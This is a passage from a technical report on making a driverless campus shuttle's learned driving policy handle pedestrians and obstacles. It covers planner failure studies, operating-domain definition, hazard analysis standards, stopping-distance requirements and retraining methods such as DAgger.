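E is a penalty that grows as the plan extends beyond a safe stopping point, and η sets the correction's strength. The simulator supplied the obstacle's exact position and size, which determined the stopping point. With this correction, the share of plans entering the obstacle's space fell from 58.1% to 14.5% at the first six sites and from 65.0% to 6.0% at the others. At the first six sites, all the remaining failures occurred with obstacles eight metres away, which left too little room to stop. In the 24 scenes that required braking, collisions fell from 13 to zero.

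The same network could therefore stop safely when made to take the obstacle into account, so an inability to brake probably did not cause the original failures. The experiment was a diagnosis rather than a finished remedy, because the correction used perfect information and was always switched on in the closed-loop test, where the vehicle typically stopped with about 18 metres to spare. When the researchers instead estimated the obstacle's position from the model's own features, the best version reduced the 65.0% to 11.7%. That version worked only within CARLA, and in the reconstructed scenes a retrained version still had trouble telling a stopped car from a moving one.

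Recorded driving hides this fault because human drivers brake early and so rarely approach a stationary obstacle at speed. The researchers found only a handful of frames showing such an approach in nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives. A driver close to a stopped car has usually slowed already, so a model that continues the recent speed trend gives nearly the right answer. In the 273 real situations, only 2.5% of Alpamayo-1.5's plans entered the object's space. An engineer who tested only on logs would have seen that figure and not the 58.1%.

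All the hazards in the study were synthetic, and Cercola and colleagues note that an open-loop plan entering an obstacle's space does not give the probability of a crash. A classifier's success shows only that information about the obstacle is available, not that the model uses it. Two other models showed similar faults, but the study cannot establish a common cause. One of them, VaVAM, receives no explicit speed input but collided at the same rate as Alpamayo-1.5 in the same scenes. Removing the vehicle's speed from a policy's inputs is therefore unlikely to be enough to fix the fault.

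### Other planners that detect an obstacle and hit it

PlanT 2.0 receives no speed input either, because Gerstenecker and colleagues found in early experiments that adding it made the driving worse. The planner learned a different shortcut, based on the vehicle's heading. The rule-based expert that generated its training data pulled out to pass an obstacle only when the oncoming lane was free, so whenever a vehicle in the data was at an angle to its lane, the road was clear.

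Gerstenecker and colleagues manually rotated the vehicle in four scenes where oncoming traffic made it unsafe to pass. At about 10 to 15 degrees of rotation, the planned speed suddenly rose to that of normal driving, even though the oncoming cars were still there and the planner had their exact positions. Once the vehicle had begun to pull out, the planner no longer reassessed whether to pass. Training with slightly shifted and rotated starting positions reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

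The planner also responded more to familiar scenes than to the positions of objects in them. When the researchers moved a construction site into the opposite lane, the planner still swerved as if the site were in its own lane. It had learned a few fixed paths around obstacles from the expert and could not make them steeper when it started closer to an obstacle, so it planned a path that led to a collision. The shuttle could learn similar associations on a fixed route, where the same bends and buildings always occur with the same steering.

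PlanT 2.0 is unusual in having perfect knowledge of object positions, but planners that use cameras also hit objects they have detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* examined collisions in a photorealistic closed-loop simulator. It counted a threat as detected if the planner's own perception had found it in at least half of the opportunities when the threat was between 5 and 35 metres away. By this measure, the planners DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% and 95.8%, respectively, of the episodes that ended in a collision. For DiffusionDrive, the figure stayed between 89.3% and 97.8% as the threshold varied from 0.7 to 0.3.

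Detection was best for vehicles coming from the side, but DiffusionDrive still crashed in half of those episodes, so better cameras would probably not have prevented many of these crashes. Detecting a vehicle only means locating it, so some of the crashes may have come from a poor forecast of where it would go.

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, also found weak responses in real images. They took frames with a pedestrian near the vehicle's path, digitally removed the pedestrian, and compared the plans that six policies made from the two versions. They set the vehicle's speed to 4 m/s or to 8 m/s, which is almost the shuttle's top speed. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have passed within a metre of where that person went. The plan made with the pedestrian visible differed by at least half a metre and left at least half a metre more clearance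 in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). Plans covered just 2.5 seconds and the test was open-loop, so it would have missed any later braking.

Darkening the image to resemble night changed every policy's plan more than removing the pedestrian did. Some of the policies looked safe for reasons unrelated to pedestrians. DiffusionDrive rarely reached the pedestrians because it planned to travel only half as far as the human driver had. A low collision rate in the shuttle's first trial with pedestrians might likewise mean only that the shuttle drives slowly, and the benefit would disappear if the developers made it faster.

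### Obstacles that react, hide or combine

The policy's behaviour affects which situations it meets, because pedestrians, cyclists and drivers react to the shuttle. Even a recording of real campus traffic would show only how people reacted to the vehicle that recorded it.

Gerstenecker and colleagues give an example from CARLA in which a parked car pulls out in front of the vehicle at a time that depends on the vehicle's speed. PlanT 2.0 had learned to anticipate this and sometimes braked before the car moved. The early braking delayed the car, which then cut in late, a situation absent from the planner's training. With the car less than six metres away, the planner selected a speed of 36 km/h and the vehicle hit it. The parked car followed a simple script, but the same problem would arise with a human driver who waits to see what the shuttle does.

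Occlusion, where one object hides another, requires a policy to respond to something its sensors cannot detect. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van five metres ahead of the shuttle. At 30 km/h the shuttle travels 4.17 metres before its brakes act and would hit the pedestrian at about 28.5 km/h. To stop within five metres, it would have to be travelling at 16.7 km/h or less when the pedestrian appeared, so it would need to slow down as it approached the van. Nothing is hidden on an empty road, so training there does not teach a policy to slow down in this way.

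In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis and colleagues tested responses to short warning by placing each object where the vehicle would reach it in 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds. They measured how many more plans were safe when the model could see the object than when it could not. For a standing pedestrian, the gain for Alpamayo 1.5 was 35.7 percentage points with two seconds' warning, 5.1 with one second and 0.2 with half a second. In some of the shortest cases, the vehicle could not physically have stopped in time. However, excluding every case where hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed the results, so physical limits on stopping explain little of the weakness.

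The right response to one obstacle can be wrong when others are present. If a parked car blocks the shuttle's lane, moving out is correct unless a cyclist is coming the other way. PlanT 2.0's rotation fault is dangerous in this situation, and a test with only the parked car would not reveal it. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Ten kinds of obstacle give 45 pairs of different kinds and 120 sets of three, before counting positions and speeds.

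Most studies in this area test one hazard at a time. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* used a single threatening vehicle per scene and no pedestrians. DiffusionDrive did almost as well when trained to brake as hard as possible in every dangerous scene (a 33.1% collision rate) as when trained on computed escape paths (30.8%). The researchers explain that stopping usually works when there is only one threat and no cross traffic. The shuttle could therefore pass many single-obstacle tests by stopping, but stopping could cause problems on a campus road where a car is following closely or a junction must stay clear.

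### Whether scale brings a general skill of avoidance

Some researchers expect these weaknesses to shrink as models and datasets grow. Nebot and Berrio Perez argue that models trained on millions of hours of driving from large fleets show abilities that nobody programmed, including suitable responses to unusual pedestrians, roadworks and emergency vehicles. They cite early robotaxi operations in Austin as evidence that this approach works. Training on a vast range of situations should also make a policy less likely to rely on shortcuts.

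*ReactBench-AD* offers some support. Of the six models that Theodoridis and colleagues tested, the two Alpamayo models reacted far more than the others. In the same set of scenes, the share of safe plans rose by 28.8 percentage points for Alpamayo 1.5 and 22.4 points for Alpamayo 2 when the models could see a stationary car two seconds ahead. None of the other four gained more than 5.6 points, and ReCogDrive, which has about two billion parameters, gained 1.9. But the Alpamayo models also had different training data and more cameras, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size.

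Comparing the two Alpamayo models with each other gives less reason for optimism. Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters, according to NVIDIA, more than three times as many as Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* adds that it has also had further training by reinforcement learning. On scenes like those in their training data, with two seconds' warning, the two models performed as follows:

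| Object in the path | Gain in safe plans, Alpamayo 1.5 | Gain in safe plans, Alpamayo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing pedestrian | 35.1 points | 34.1 points |
| Standing pedestrian | 35.7 points | 15.9 points |
| Stationary car | 25.7 points | 25.2 points |

The larger model was no better in any of the three cases and gained less than half as much for standing pedestrians. The two models' outputs mentioned the pedestrian standing in the lane at similar rates, 60% and 56% of the time, but the larger model braked less. The best of these results was for Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian, where 62% of the plans were still unsafe.

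More training on ordinary driving can also weaken the response to an obstacle. Theodoridis and colleagues compared ReCogDrive after each of its three training stages at speeds below 20 km/h. Its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8. Over the same stages, the gain from seeing a stationary car fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. A change in the network's output stage may explain part of the first drop, but the pattern still fits the NoCrash result that ten times as much driving data did not help in dense traffic.

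This evidence does not refute the case for scale. The tests cover two sizes of one model family, are open-loop, and do not include the commercial systems on which Nebot and Berrio Perez base their argument. Those systems have also trained and operated among obstacles from the start, so their success would show that a policy can learn avoidance from a great deal of relevant experience, not that it can learn avoidance without it. Nebot and Berrio Perez accept that imitation struggles where examples are sparse, so they recommend a second phase of training on rare and dangerous cases.

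Large models do seem to provide a good basis for learning to avoid obstacles. Theodoridis and colleagues retrained only the trajectory-producing part of ReCogDrive, for just 276 steps, on scenes with inserted obstacles. The average gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points, with almost no loss in normal driving. The model also began to brake for animals, which were absent from the new training scenes. On unedited images of real stopped vehicles, with only the model's speed input changed to create an emergency, its share of safe plans rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. The visual part of the network had not changed, so it could probably already recognise a blocked road before the retraining, and the model had lacked only training in how to respond.

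## Redefining the operating domain, the hazards and the requirements

Retraining can teach a policy to respond to obstacles, but the developers must first decide which obstacles it has to handle and what counts as handling them. The shuttle's operational design domain (ODD) changes when pedestrians, parked cars and traffic are added. The developers start by defining the new ODD and identifying its hazards. They then decide which evidence from the earlier validation still applies, and set testable requirements.

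ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2021), usually called ISO 22737, fits the shuttle closely because it covers driverless vehicles that follow predefined routes at up to 32 km/h, and its intended uses include university campuses. These vehicles must be able to detect an imminent collision, brake or steer to avoid it, and warn other road users. Developers must also carry out a hazard analysis and follow two broader safety standards, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448.

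### Step 1: Write the new ODD

In Shakeri's example ODD, one statement excludes pedestrians and others limit road type and speed. Each statement narrows the ODD, so deleting the exclusion would require the system to handle pedestrians of every kind, in any number and at any speed. The shuttle's developers should instead replace the exclusion with limits they can test.

A standard taxonomy of operating conditions makes it harder to overlook one. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), or ISO 34503, divides them into scenery (things with a fixed position, such as roads and traffic lights), environmental conditions (weather, light and connectivity) and dynamic elements (things that can move). For the shuttle, nearly all the changes are in the dynamic elements. *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), a specification for the British standards body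 BSI also called PAS 1883, breaks these down into the density, volume, flow and types of traffic, and the presence of special vehicles such as ambulances. Parked vehicles count as traffic, which makes sense on a campus because any of them may pull out. The newer version, BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain*, is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and adds attributes for vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians and cyclists.

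An ODD can follow a taxonomy and still be imprecise. Khastgir's example ODD for a trial in London's Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park allows wind of up to 15 m/s and rain of up to 10 mm/h, but its only entry for moving obstacles is "vulnerable road users, animals, non-motorized agents", without any numbers. A tester could not tell from this entry whether the vehicle must handle one pedestrian or a crowd leaving a stadium.

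The shuttle's new ODD might describe obstacles as follows. The figures are invented, and the university would replace them with counts from its own route.

| Obstacle | Speed | Density | Behaviour to handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians, including children and wheelchair users | 0–15 km/h | Up to 20 within 30 m | Crossing anywhere, stepping out from behind vehicles, walking along the lane |
| Cyclists and scooter riders | 0–25 km/h | Up to 5 within 30 m | Overtaking, approaching head-on, swerving round parked cars |
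| Moving cars, vans and buses | 0–40 km/h | Up to 6 within 50 m | Cutting in, reversing, failing to give way |
| Parked vehicles | 0 km/h | Unbroken rows on one side | Pulling out, opening a door, blocking the lane |
| Animals and debris | 0–20 km/h | One at a time | Running across, lying in the lane |

The wording of an ODD also matters because, under ISO 34503, a general term covers everything beneath it in the taxonomy, and naming a zone includes everything inside it unless the developers exclude it. An ODD defined as "the campus" would therefore include delivery lorries and graduation day. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes permissive definitions, which allow whatever they do not exclude, from restrictive ones, which allow only what they list. The restrictive form is safer for the shuttle because it keeps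 unforeseen obstacles outside the ODD until someone has considered them.

ISO 34503 separates the ODD from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will run, so excluding children from the ODD does not keep them off the shuttle's route. The standard therefore calls for the vehicle to detect an approaching ODD boundary early enough to slow down, stop safely or hand over control. That can work for rain that builds up over several minutes, and the university can suspend the service on festival days. But if a child runs into the road, the shuttle leaves its ODD at the moment it has to brake, so anything that could plausibly appear within its stopping distance has to be inside the ODD.

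*How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* (Koopman and Fratrik, 2019) lists many factors drawn from the pair's work on autonomous vehicle projects. People may be cooperative, uncooperative, malicious, drunk, injured, directing traffic or unaware that the vehicle drives itself. The list also includes funeral processions, street dining, downed power lines and farm animals, as well as things for which a vehicle should not brake, such as falling leaves or a bouncing drink can. This last group matters to the shuttle because a policy that has just learned to stop for obstacles may start stopping for these things too.

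Koopman and Fratrik arrange the factors along four axes: the ODD, objects and events, the vehicle's own manoeuvres, and faults. Developers should either exclude each combination of factors across the axes or make sure the vehicle can handle it. The paper lists 8 entries for the ODD, 17 for objects and events, 4 for manoeuvres and 21 for faults, which gives 11,424 combinations. Most entries cover several things, so the real number is far higher. A fixed campus route removes many combinations, and Koopman and Fratrik accept that a limited ODD shortens the list. They also call their list "almost certainly incomplete".

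### Step 2: Find the hazards

ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, such as a brake computer that stops responding. In its hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result in three ways. Severity runs from S0 to S3, exposure (how often the situation arises) from E0 to E4, and controllability (whether the people involved could still avoid harm) from C0 to C3, the hardest to control. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, where D has the strictest design and testing requirements. If no rating is zero, engineers can find the level by adding the three numbers. A total of 10 means D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A, while a lower total requires no integrity level.

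Suppose the shuttle's brakes fail with a pedestrian ahead. In the old ODD this situation had an exposure of E0, so it received no integrity level. On a busy campus a pedestrian may be ahead for more than a tenth of the driving time, which means E4. The impact could kill (S3), and the shuttle has no driver to prevent it and the pedestrian can't be relied on to do so (C3). The three class numbers add up to 10, so the event now needs level D, even though the brakes are the same.

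ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers harm that occurs when every part works as built. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021) describes how such harm develops. It begins with an insufficiency, which may be a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A triggering condition, such as glare, turns the insufficiency into wrong behaviour, such as a missed detection. Later components may correct the error, as when object tracking fills in a single missed frame. If they do not, the vehicle may fail to brake and harm someone who is close enough. The planners that detected obstacles and hit them fall under this standard, because nothing in them had broken.

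**STPA** (system-theoretic process analysis), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts diagram what controls what, including people such as remote operators. For each command, they consider four ways it could be unsafe. For braking, the shuttle might fail to brake when it should, brake when it should not, brake too late, or release the brakes too soon. They then work out how each could happen. STPA is good for finding dangerous interactions between parts that all work correctly, but it does not estimate how likely those interactions are.

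The methods overlap, but each tends to reveal different problems when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van:

| Method | What it might find at the van |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | A camera or brake computer fails as the pedestrian appears |
| ISO 21448 | The policy passes the van at 30 km/h because it never learned to slow down for hidden spaces |
| STPA | A remote operator tells the stopped shuttle to continue without being able to see a second pedestrian behind the van |

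Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, analyse nearly the same hazard for automated valet parking. They use a fault tree, which works back from the harm to its causes. The causes include a person being present, a failure to detect that person and brake performance. They link each cause to operating conditions such as light, rain, road surface and speed, which then become attributes of the ODD.

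The shuttle's tree needs two changes. The parking system has an emergency brake that acts whenever the detector finds an obstacle within a critical distance, so the analysis has no branch for a planner that detects a person and keeps driving. A learned policy needs that branch. The analysis also puts every speed below 31 km/h in one "low" band. The shuttle would always be in that band, although its speed within the band decides whether it can stop. For the shuttle, the tree becomes:

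collision = pedestrian enters the path AND (late detection OR no braking decision OR weak brakes OR too much speed for the view)

The last branch can cause a collision even if the sensors, the policy's reaction and the brakes all work perfectly. A crash in Santa Monica in January 2026 may be an example. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car struck a child who had run from behind a double-parked SUV near a school at drop-off time. Other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and Waymo reported minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (27 to under 10 km/h) before contact (Education Week, 2026). If so, detection and braking both worked, and the remaining question is whether the car should have been going more slowly past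 those vehicles.

### Step 3: Decide which old evidence still counts

Skoglund and colleagues treat the ODD as a controlled safety document, in which each change needs a recorded reason, an approval and an analysis of its effect on system safety. For the shuttle, that means going through the old evidence item by item.

The developers should begin with the hazards from Step 2 and work out what evidence each requires before they look at what the old tests can supply. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (Loba, Graubohm et al., 2026) repeats a warning that teams who gather evidence first tend to build their argument around whatever they have, a bias that has already led to severe incidents in aviation and elsewhere. A record of 10,000 km without a failure makes this mistake easy to make.

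| Old evidence | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-free hours of the computers, sensors and steering | Kept | This hardware does much the same work on a busy road |
| Survey of the route's bends, junctions and slopes | Kept | The roads have not changed |
| Localisation accuracy | Kept if it holds in traffic | People and parked vehicles can hide the landmarks the shuttle uses |
| Brake reliability | Kept if the brakes pass emergency-stop tests | The record covers gentle, planned stops |
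| Accuracy in following the planned path | Kept if it holds in hard braking and sharp turns | Empty roads never required either |
| Lane keeping by the policy | Kept only if the policy is unchanged and traffic does not disturb it | Retraining produces a new policy, and traffic can upset skills that a policy shows when alone |
| Passenger comfort | Void | Stops for pedestrians will be harder and more frequent |
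| No collisions in 10,000 km | Void | There was nothing in the way to hit |
| Hazard ratings that involve other road users | Void | They assumed that nobody else was there |

Retraining will also invalidate the lane-keeping record, so the developers will have to repeat those tests with the new policy. The old results remain useful as a baseline for how well the new policy should drive on a clear road. If the new policy needs a more powerful computer, some of the hardware evidence will no longer apply either.

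### Step 4: Turn the hazards into measurable requirements

"The shuttle must be careful near parked vans" is not a requirement that anyone can test. A speed limit is, and basic mechanics supplies it. If the shuttle travels at speed v, its brakes act after a delay t, and it then slows at a constant rate a, its stopping distance is:

d = vt + v²/2a

From 30 km/h (8.33 m/s), with its 0.5 s delay and braking at 4 m/s², the shuttle needs 12.85 m. Now suppose a pedestrian steps out 10 m ahead. The shuttle covers 4.17 m before the brakes act, which leaves 5.83 m for braking. Its speed on impact is:

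√(v² − 2a × 5.83) = √(69.4 − 46.7) = 4.77 m/s, or about 17 km/h

To find the speed at which the shuttle would just stop in time, set d to 10 m and solve for v:

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad) = −2 + √(4 + 80) = 7.17 m/s, or about 26 km/h

If the vehicle slows by just over 4 km/h before the van, it stops in time instead of colliding at 17 km/h. A longer delay quickly removes this advantage.

| Delay before the brakes act | Stopping distance from 30 km/h | Impact speed at 10 m | Highest speed that avoids impact at 10 m |
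|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 12.8 m | 17.2 km/h | 25.8 km/h |
| 0.75 s | 14.9 m | 22.6 km/h | 23.2 km/h |
| 1.0 s | 17.0 m | 27.0 km/h | 20.9 km/h |
| 1.5 s | 21.2 m | 30.0 km/h | 17.2 km/h |

With a delay of 1.5 s, the shuttle reaches the pedestrian before it starts to brake. The delay includes the time the policy needs to recognise the danger and commit to braking, so a larger, slower model could make the shuttle less safe even if it made better decisions. A delay of half a second is also hard for a learned planner to achieve. At 30 km/h the shuttle covers 10 m in 1.2 s, and Theodoridis and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 hardly responded to a standing pedestrian with one second's warning.

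The shuttle's safe speed past the van also depends on how hard it is allowed to brake. If the developers keep to the 2.4 m/s² limit for standing passengers, the shuttle must pass the van at no more than 21 km/h. They could instead allow harder emergency braking and require everyone to sit.

All these figures assume a level road with good grip and brakes that reach full strength at once. They also leave no gap between the stopped shuttle and the pedestrian. At 24 km/h the shuttle would stop in 8.9 m, leaving about a metre. The developers might therefore write these requirements:

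- Where a pedestrian could first appear 10 m ahead, the shuttle passes at no more than 24 km/h. Where the view is shorter, the formula sets a lower limit.
- Braking at 4 m/s² begins within 0.5 s of the pedestrian becoming visible to the sensors.
- The shuttle stops at least 1 m short of the pedestrian and stays there until the path is clear.
- The shuttle makes no more than one unnecessary hard stop per 500 km.

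Without the last requirement, a shuttle that often braked when there was no obstacle could meet the others. ISO 22737 includes tests for such false alarms. The following-distance rules that a safety layer can enforce while driving are based on the same stopping-distance formula.

The 10 m figure is the weak point because it depends on where the van stands, how widely the shuttle passes it and how suddenly the pedestrian emerges. To stop for someone who steps out two metres ahead, the shuttle would have to be travelling at under 9 km/h. Driving that slowly past every parked vehicle would annoy passengers and invite risky overtaking. The university can partly avoid this dilemma by banning parking near popular crossing points, which lets the shuttle detect people earlier. Zhang and colleagues argue that an automated vehicle should tolerate some misbehaviour by other road users, but someone still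 has to decide how much.

### Setting the acceptance criteria

According to Loba and colleagues, the car industry usually defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. The shuttle will always have some residual risk, so the definition is of little use until someone decides how much risk is reasonable. To decide this, developers commonly use a comparison with human drivers, a numerical target, or both.

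The human comparison is easy to explain, as it requires the shuttle to do no worse than a careful, competent driver in the same situation. According to Education Week, Waymo defended its car after the Santa Monica crash by comparing it with a model of "a fully attentive human driver". The result of such a comparison depends heavily on the starting situation.

Suppose a human driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². At 30 km/h, with a pedestrian stepping out 10 m ahead, this driver would hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. The shuttle would hit the pedestrian at 17 km/h. But a careful driver who saw the van might already have slowed to 20 km/h, and would then have stopped in under 8 m. The shuttle therefore passes if the comparison starts when the pedestrian appears, but fails if it starts on the approach to the van. The comparison should start early enough to include the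 driver's choice of speed, since careful driving depends largely on anticipation.

It is also unclear which human drivers should set the standard. Crash statistics include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and nobody keeps separate figures for the careful ones. A shuttle could also match the average human crash rate but fail in different ways. It might avoid every crash caused by inattention and still occasionally drive into a stationary person in plain view. People are unlikely to accept such crashes even if the yearly total matches that of human drivers.

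A numerical target avoids the argument about which driver to use, and engineers can divide it among the hazards. Suppose the university accepts at most one collision with a person per million kilometres, and a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle in front of the shuttle once every 1,000 km, or 1,000 times per million kilometres. If engineers allot a tenth of the allowance to this hazard, the shuttle may hit the pedestrian in at most one encounter in 10,000. If the encounters are ten times as frequent, the limit tightens to one in 100,000.

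Declining to set a numerical target does not reduce the risk, and publishing one at least lets the people who walk on the campus dispute it. The usual ethical objection is that the operator is then stating in advance how many people it is prepared to see hurt. The practical objections are stronger. Very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate before release, and an operator can lower a rate per kilometre by driving more on empty roads. If the university ran the shuttle half the time at night on deserted roads, its collision rate per kilometre would fall by about half, but the danger to each daytime pedestrian would stay the same.

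A limit per encounter removes that last problem, so it suits the shuttle better than a limit per kilometre. The university can then use the comparison with a careful driver to set how the shuttle should behave in each encounter, including how fast it approaches. To convert between the two limits, the university needs to know how often people step out on its route, which it cannot learn from the old record. It can measure this before the shuttle drives among them, by filming the route or by sending a human driver round it in a vehicle with the same sensors.

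## Retraining with obstacles and checking the new policy

Retraining can supply examples of obstacles paired with the right response, which the empty roads lacked. It can work quickly, and ReCogDrive learned to brake after only 276 training steps on scenes with inserted obstacles. But retraining also produces a different policy. The weights that make the shuttle brake for a pedestrian also steer it round an empty bend, so adjusting them for one task can worsen its performance on the other, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

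The usual way to preserve a planner's old skills is to keep old examples in the training data, but this does not guarantee that the skills survive. When Zhong and colleagues retrained SimLingo on situations caused by its own mistakes, they mixed one part original data with three parts new data. On Fail2Drive's familiar routes, its success rate barely changed (79.3% before and 80.0% after), but its driving score fell from 82.6 to 80.2. The loss is small, and some of it may come from a newer vision-language component they also installed.

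### Recorded and reconstructed encounters

The simplest source of experience with obstacles is a recording of someone driving among them. If the university sends a human driver round the campus to count pedestrians, those drives could also supply recordings. The recordings would show real pedestrians from the right camera positions, but few emergencies, because careful drivers avoid them.

The choice of scenes matters more than their number. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *CorrectAD*, tried several ways of enlarging the training data of UniAD, which had a collision rate of 0.31% on recorded drives. Adding random copies of existing scenes raised the rate to 0.35%, and adding computer-generated scenes that did not target the planner's failures left it at 0.31%. The team also used a vision-language model to identify why the planner had failed in particular scenes and describe the data it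 needed. Adding generated scenes that matched those descriptions cut the rate to 0.19%. The test was open-loop, so it does not show how the planner would have driven. CorrectAD also takes the arrangement of vehicles and people in its new scenes from existing recordings, and the shuttle's empty-road logs contain no such arrangements.

Simulated accidents can provide the missing emergencies. Li and colleagues trained their policy on reconstructed crashes and labelled each image "danger" or "safe" by the car's position and heading, so the detection network learned from near misses as well as crashes. Training on a crash on a straight road did not prepare the policy for a curve, so the shuttle's developers would need simulated accidents at every kind of bend, junction and crossing on the route.

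### Expert labels where the policy goes wrong

Dataset aggregation, or DAgger, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011, adds the expert's response to situations that the policy itself reaches. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TakeAD*, used a version with these steps:

1. Train a policy by imitation on the existing recordings.
2. Let the policy drive in a simulator while an expert program, which knows the exact position of everything in the scene, calculates what it would do instead.
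3. If the expert predicts a collision, or its steering differs too much from the policy's, give it control for two seconds and record its driving.
4. Add the new recordings to all the earlier data and retrain the policy on the whole collection.
5. Return to step 2 with the retrained policy.

In the original method, the expert labels every situation the policy reaches, not only those around a takeover. Li and colleagues give its guarantee for a drive of T decisions after N rounds:

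J(π) ≤ Tε_min + Tε_regret + O(f(T, l_max)/N)

J is again the expected total cost. ε_min is the lowest average error that any single policy could achieve on all the data collected, and ε_regret is how much worse the successive policies did than that one. The last term depends on the length of the drive and the largest possible loss, l_max, and shrinks with more rounds. The error now grows with T instead of T². In the earlier example of a one-minute drive with one wrong decision in 10,000, the squared bound was 36 times the maximum cost of a decision. The corresponding term here is 600 × 0.0001, or 0.06. The guarantee still covers only the situations the policy meets during training, so a shuttle trained with DAgger in an empty simulator would learn nothing about pedestrians.

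The measured gains are smaller than one might expect from the mathematics. Liu and colleagues found that DAgger alone raised the success rate on the Bench2Drive benchmark from 25.4% to 29.8%. They explain that imitation makes the expert's action more likely but does not suppress the policy's bad one. A second stage, which trained the policy to prefer the expert's action over its own, raised the success rate to 34.9%. Repeating both stages raised it to 40.8% by the fourth round, after which it stopped improving.

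Zhong and colleagues found that a conventional version of DAgger barely improved SimLingo, raising its success rate on the same benchmark from 66.4% to 66.7%. Some of the expert's labels were unsafe. In the two seconds before a collision, about 30% of the expert's plans would still have led to a crash, and in the final second, 43% would have. The expert usually braked along its planned path, even when it was too late for braking alone to work.

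Zhong and colleagues therefore simulated each of the expert's plans before using it as a label, and let the expert steer aside as well as brake. They also removed information from the expert's input that the policy's camera could not provide. This matters for the shuttle because an expert that is given the position of a pedestrian hidden behind a van will brake only when someone is there. The camera image shows the same van either way, so the policy can't learn the difference and needs to learn to slow down for the van. With these changes, SimLingo's success rate rose to 73.5%, although the modified expert itself succeeded less often than the original (81.8% against 92.3%).

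### Learning from failures and penalties

A policy can also learn from its failures without an expert. Arasteh, Elmahgiubi and colleagues (2024), in *Validity Learning on Failures*, ran a planner through short recorded scenes and kept those in which it failed. For each scene, they generated possible trajectories and checked them against the recorded movements of the other road users. They then trained the planner to minimise −log ΣP(τ), where the sum is the total probability the planner gives to the valid trajectories τ. A trajectory that left the vehicle stuck counted as invalid, so the planner could not succeed by staying still.

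With perfect information about the scene, training that included failures raised the planner's success rate on Bench2Drive from 49% to 72%. The same training on the expert's recordings alone left it at 49%, which suggests that the gain came from the failures and not from the new formula. A combination of imitation and reinforcement learning reached 60%.

In reinforcement learning, a collision penalty has an effect only when there are obstacles to hit. Wang, Amini and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Interactive Driving Policies via Data-driven Simulation*, inserted virtual cars into about an hour and a half of recorded driving and trained a policy to steer past them. The penalty was proportional to the overlap between the other car and an enlarged outline of the policy's own car, so it began before contact. They then ran the policy in a real car at about 15 km/h. The safety driver intervened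 in none of the 33 trials with a stationary car and in three of the 30 with a moving one. In one of those three, the policy cut back in after the car it was passing had left the camera's view.

The policy needed no interventions in 33 trials, but its failure rate could be almost 9%, and it could not brake. The method is still attractive for the shuttle, whose recordings of empty roads could serve as backgrounds for virtual pedestrians. The 10,000 km of driving may be more useful for training than as evidence of safety.

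The size of the collision penalty must be chosen carefully. Suppose the policy earns two points for progress when it passes a parked van and loses 1,000 if it collides. Standing still then scores better than trying to pass whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 0.2%. An untrained policy's chance will easily exceed that, so it may learn to wait behind the van forever.

A safety layer can reduce crashes during this learning. *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages* (Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah, 2021) adds two braking rules to a policy learning to follow another car. One rule uses the gap divided by the vehicle's own speed, and the other uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. Each rule sets a minimum level of braking, and the vehicle applies the higher minimum unless the policy chooses to brake harder.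 If the shuttle were travelling at 30 km/h with a pedestrian 10 m ahead, the time to collision would be 1.2 s, and the second rule would require at least 80% of full braking.

The policy crashed 30 times during training without the layer and never with it. Kuutti and colleagues then switched the layer off for testing. A deliberately small network trained without the layer crashed in all 120 test runs, while one trained with it never crashed. Neither version of a larger network crashed, so the benefit there was slight. Testing with the layer off is good practice because a policy that depends on the layer's constant intervention can otherwise look safe. The experiment covered only car-following in a single highway lane, and the policy received exact speeds and distances instead of camera images.

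### Writing down what the data must contain

The developers need to justify the training data as well as the method. AMLAS, a University of York method for assuring machine learning, asks for data that are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked vehicle, the shuttle's requirement might read as follows, with invented figures:

| Property | Requirement |
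|---|---|
| Relevance | Every example uses the shuttle's camera positions, speeds of 0–30 km/h, and roads like those on its route |
| Completeness | At least 20 encounters for each combination of four distances at which the pedestrian appears (5, 10, 15 and 20 m), three approach speeds, two sides of the road, three kinds of pedestrian (adult, child, wheelchair user) and four conditions of light and weather |
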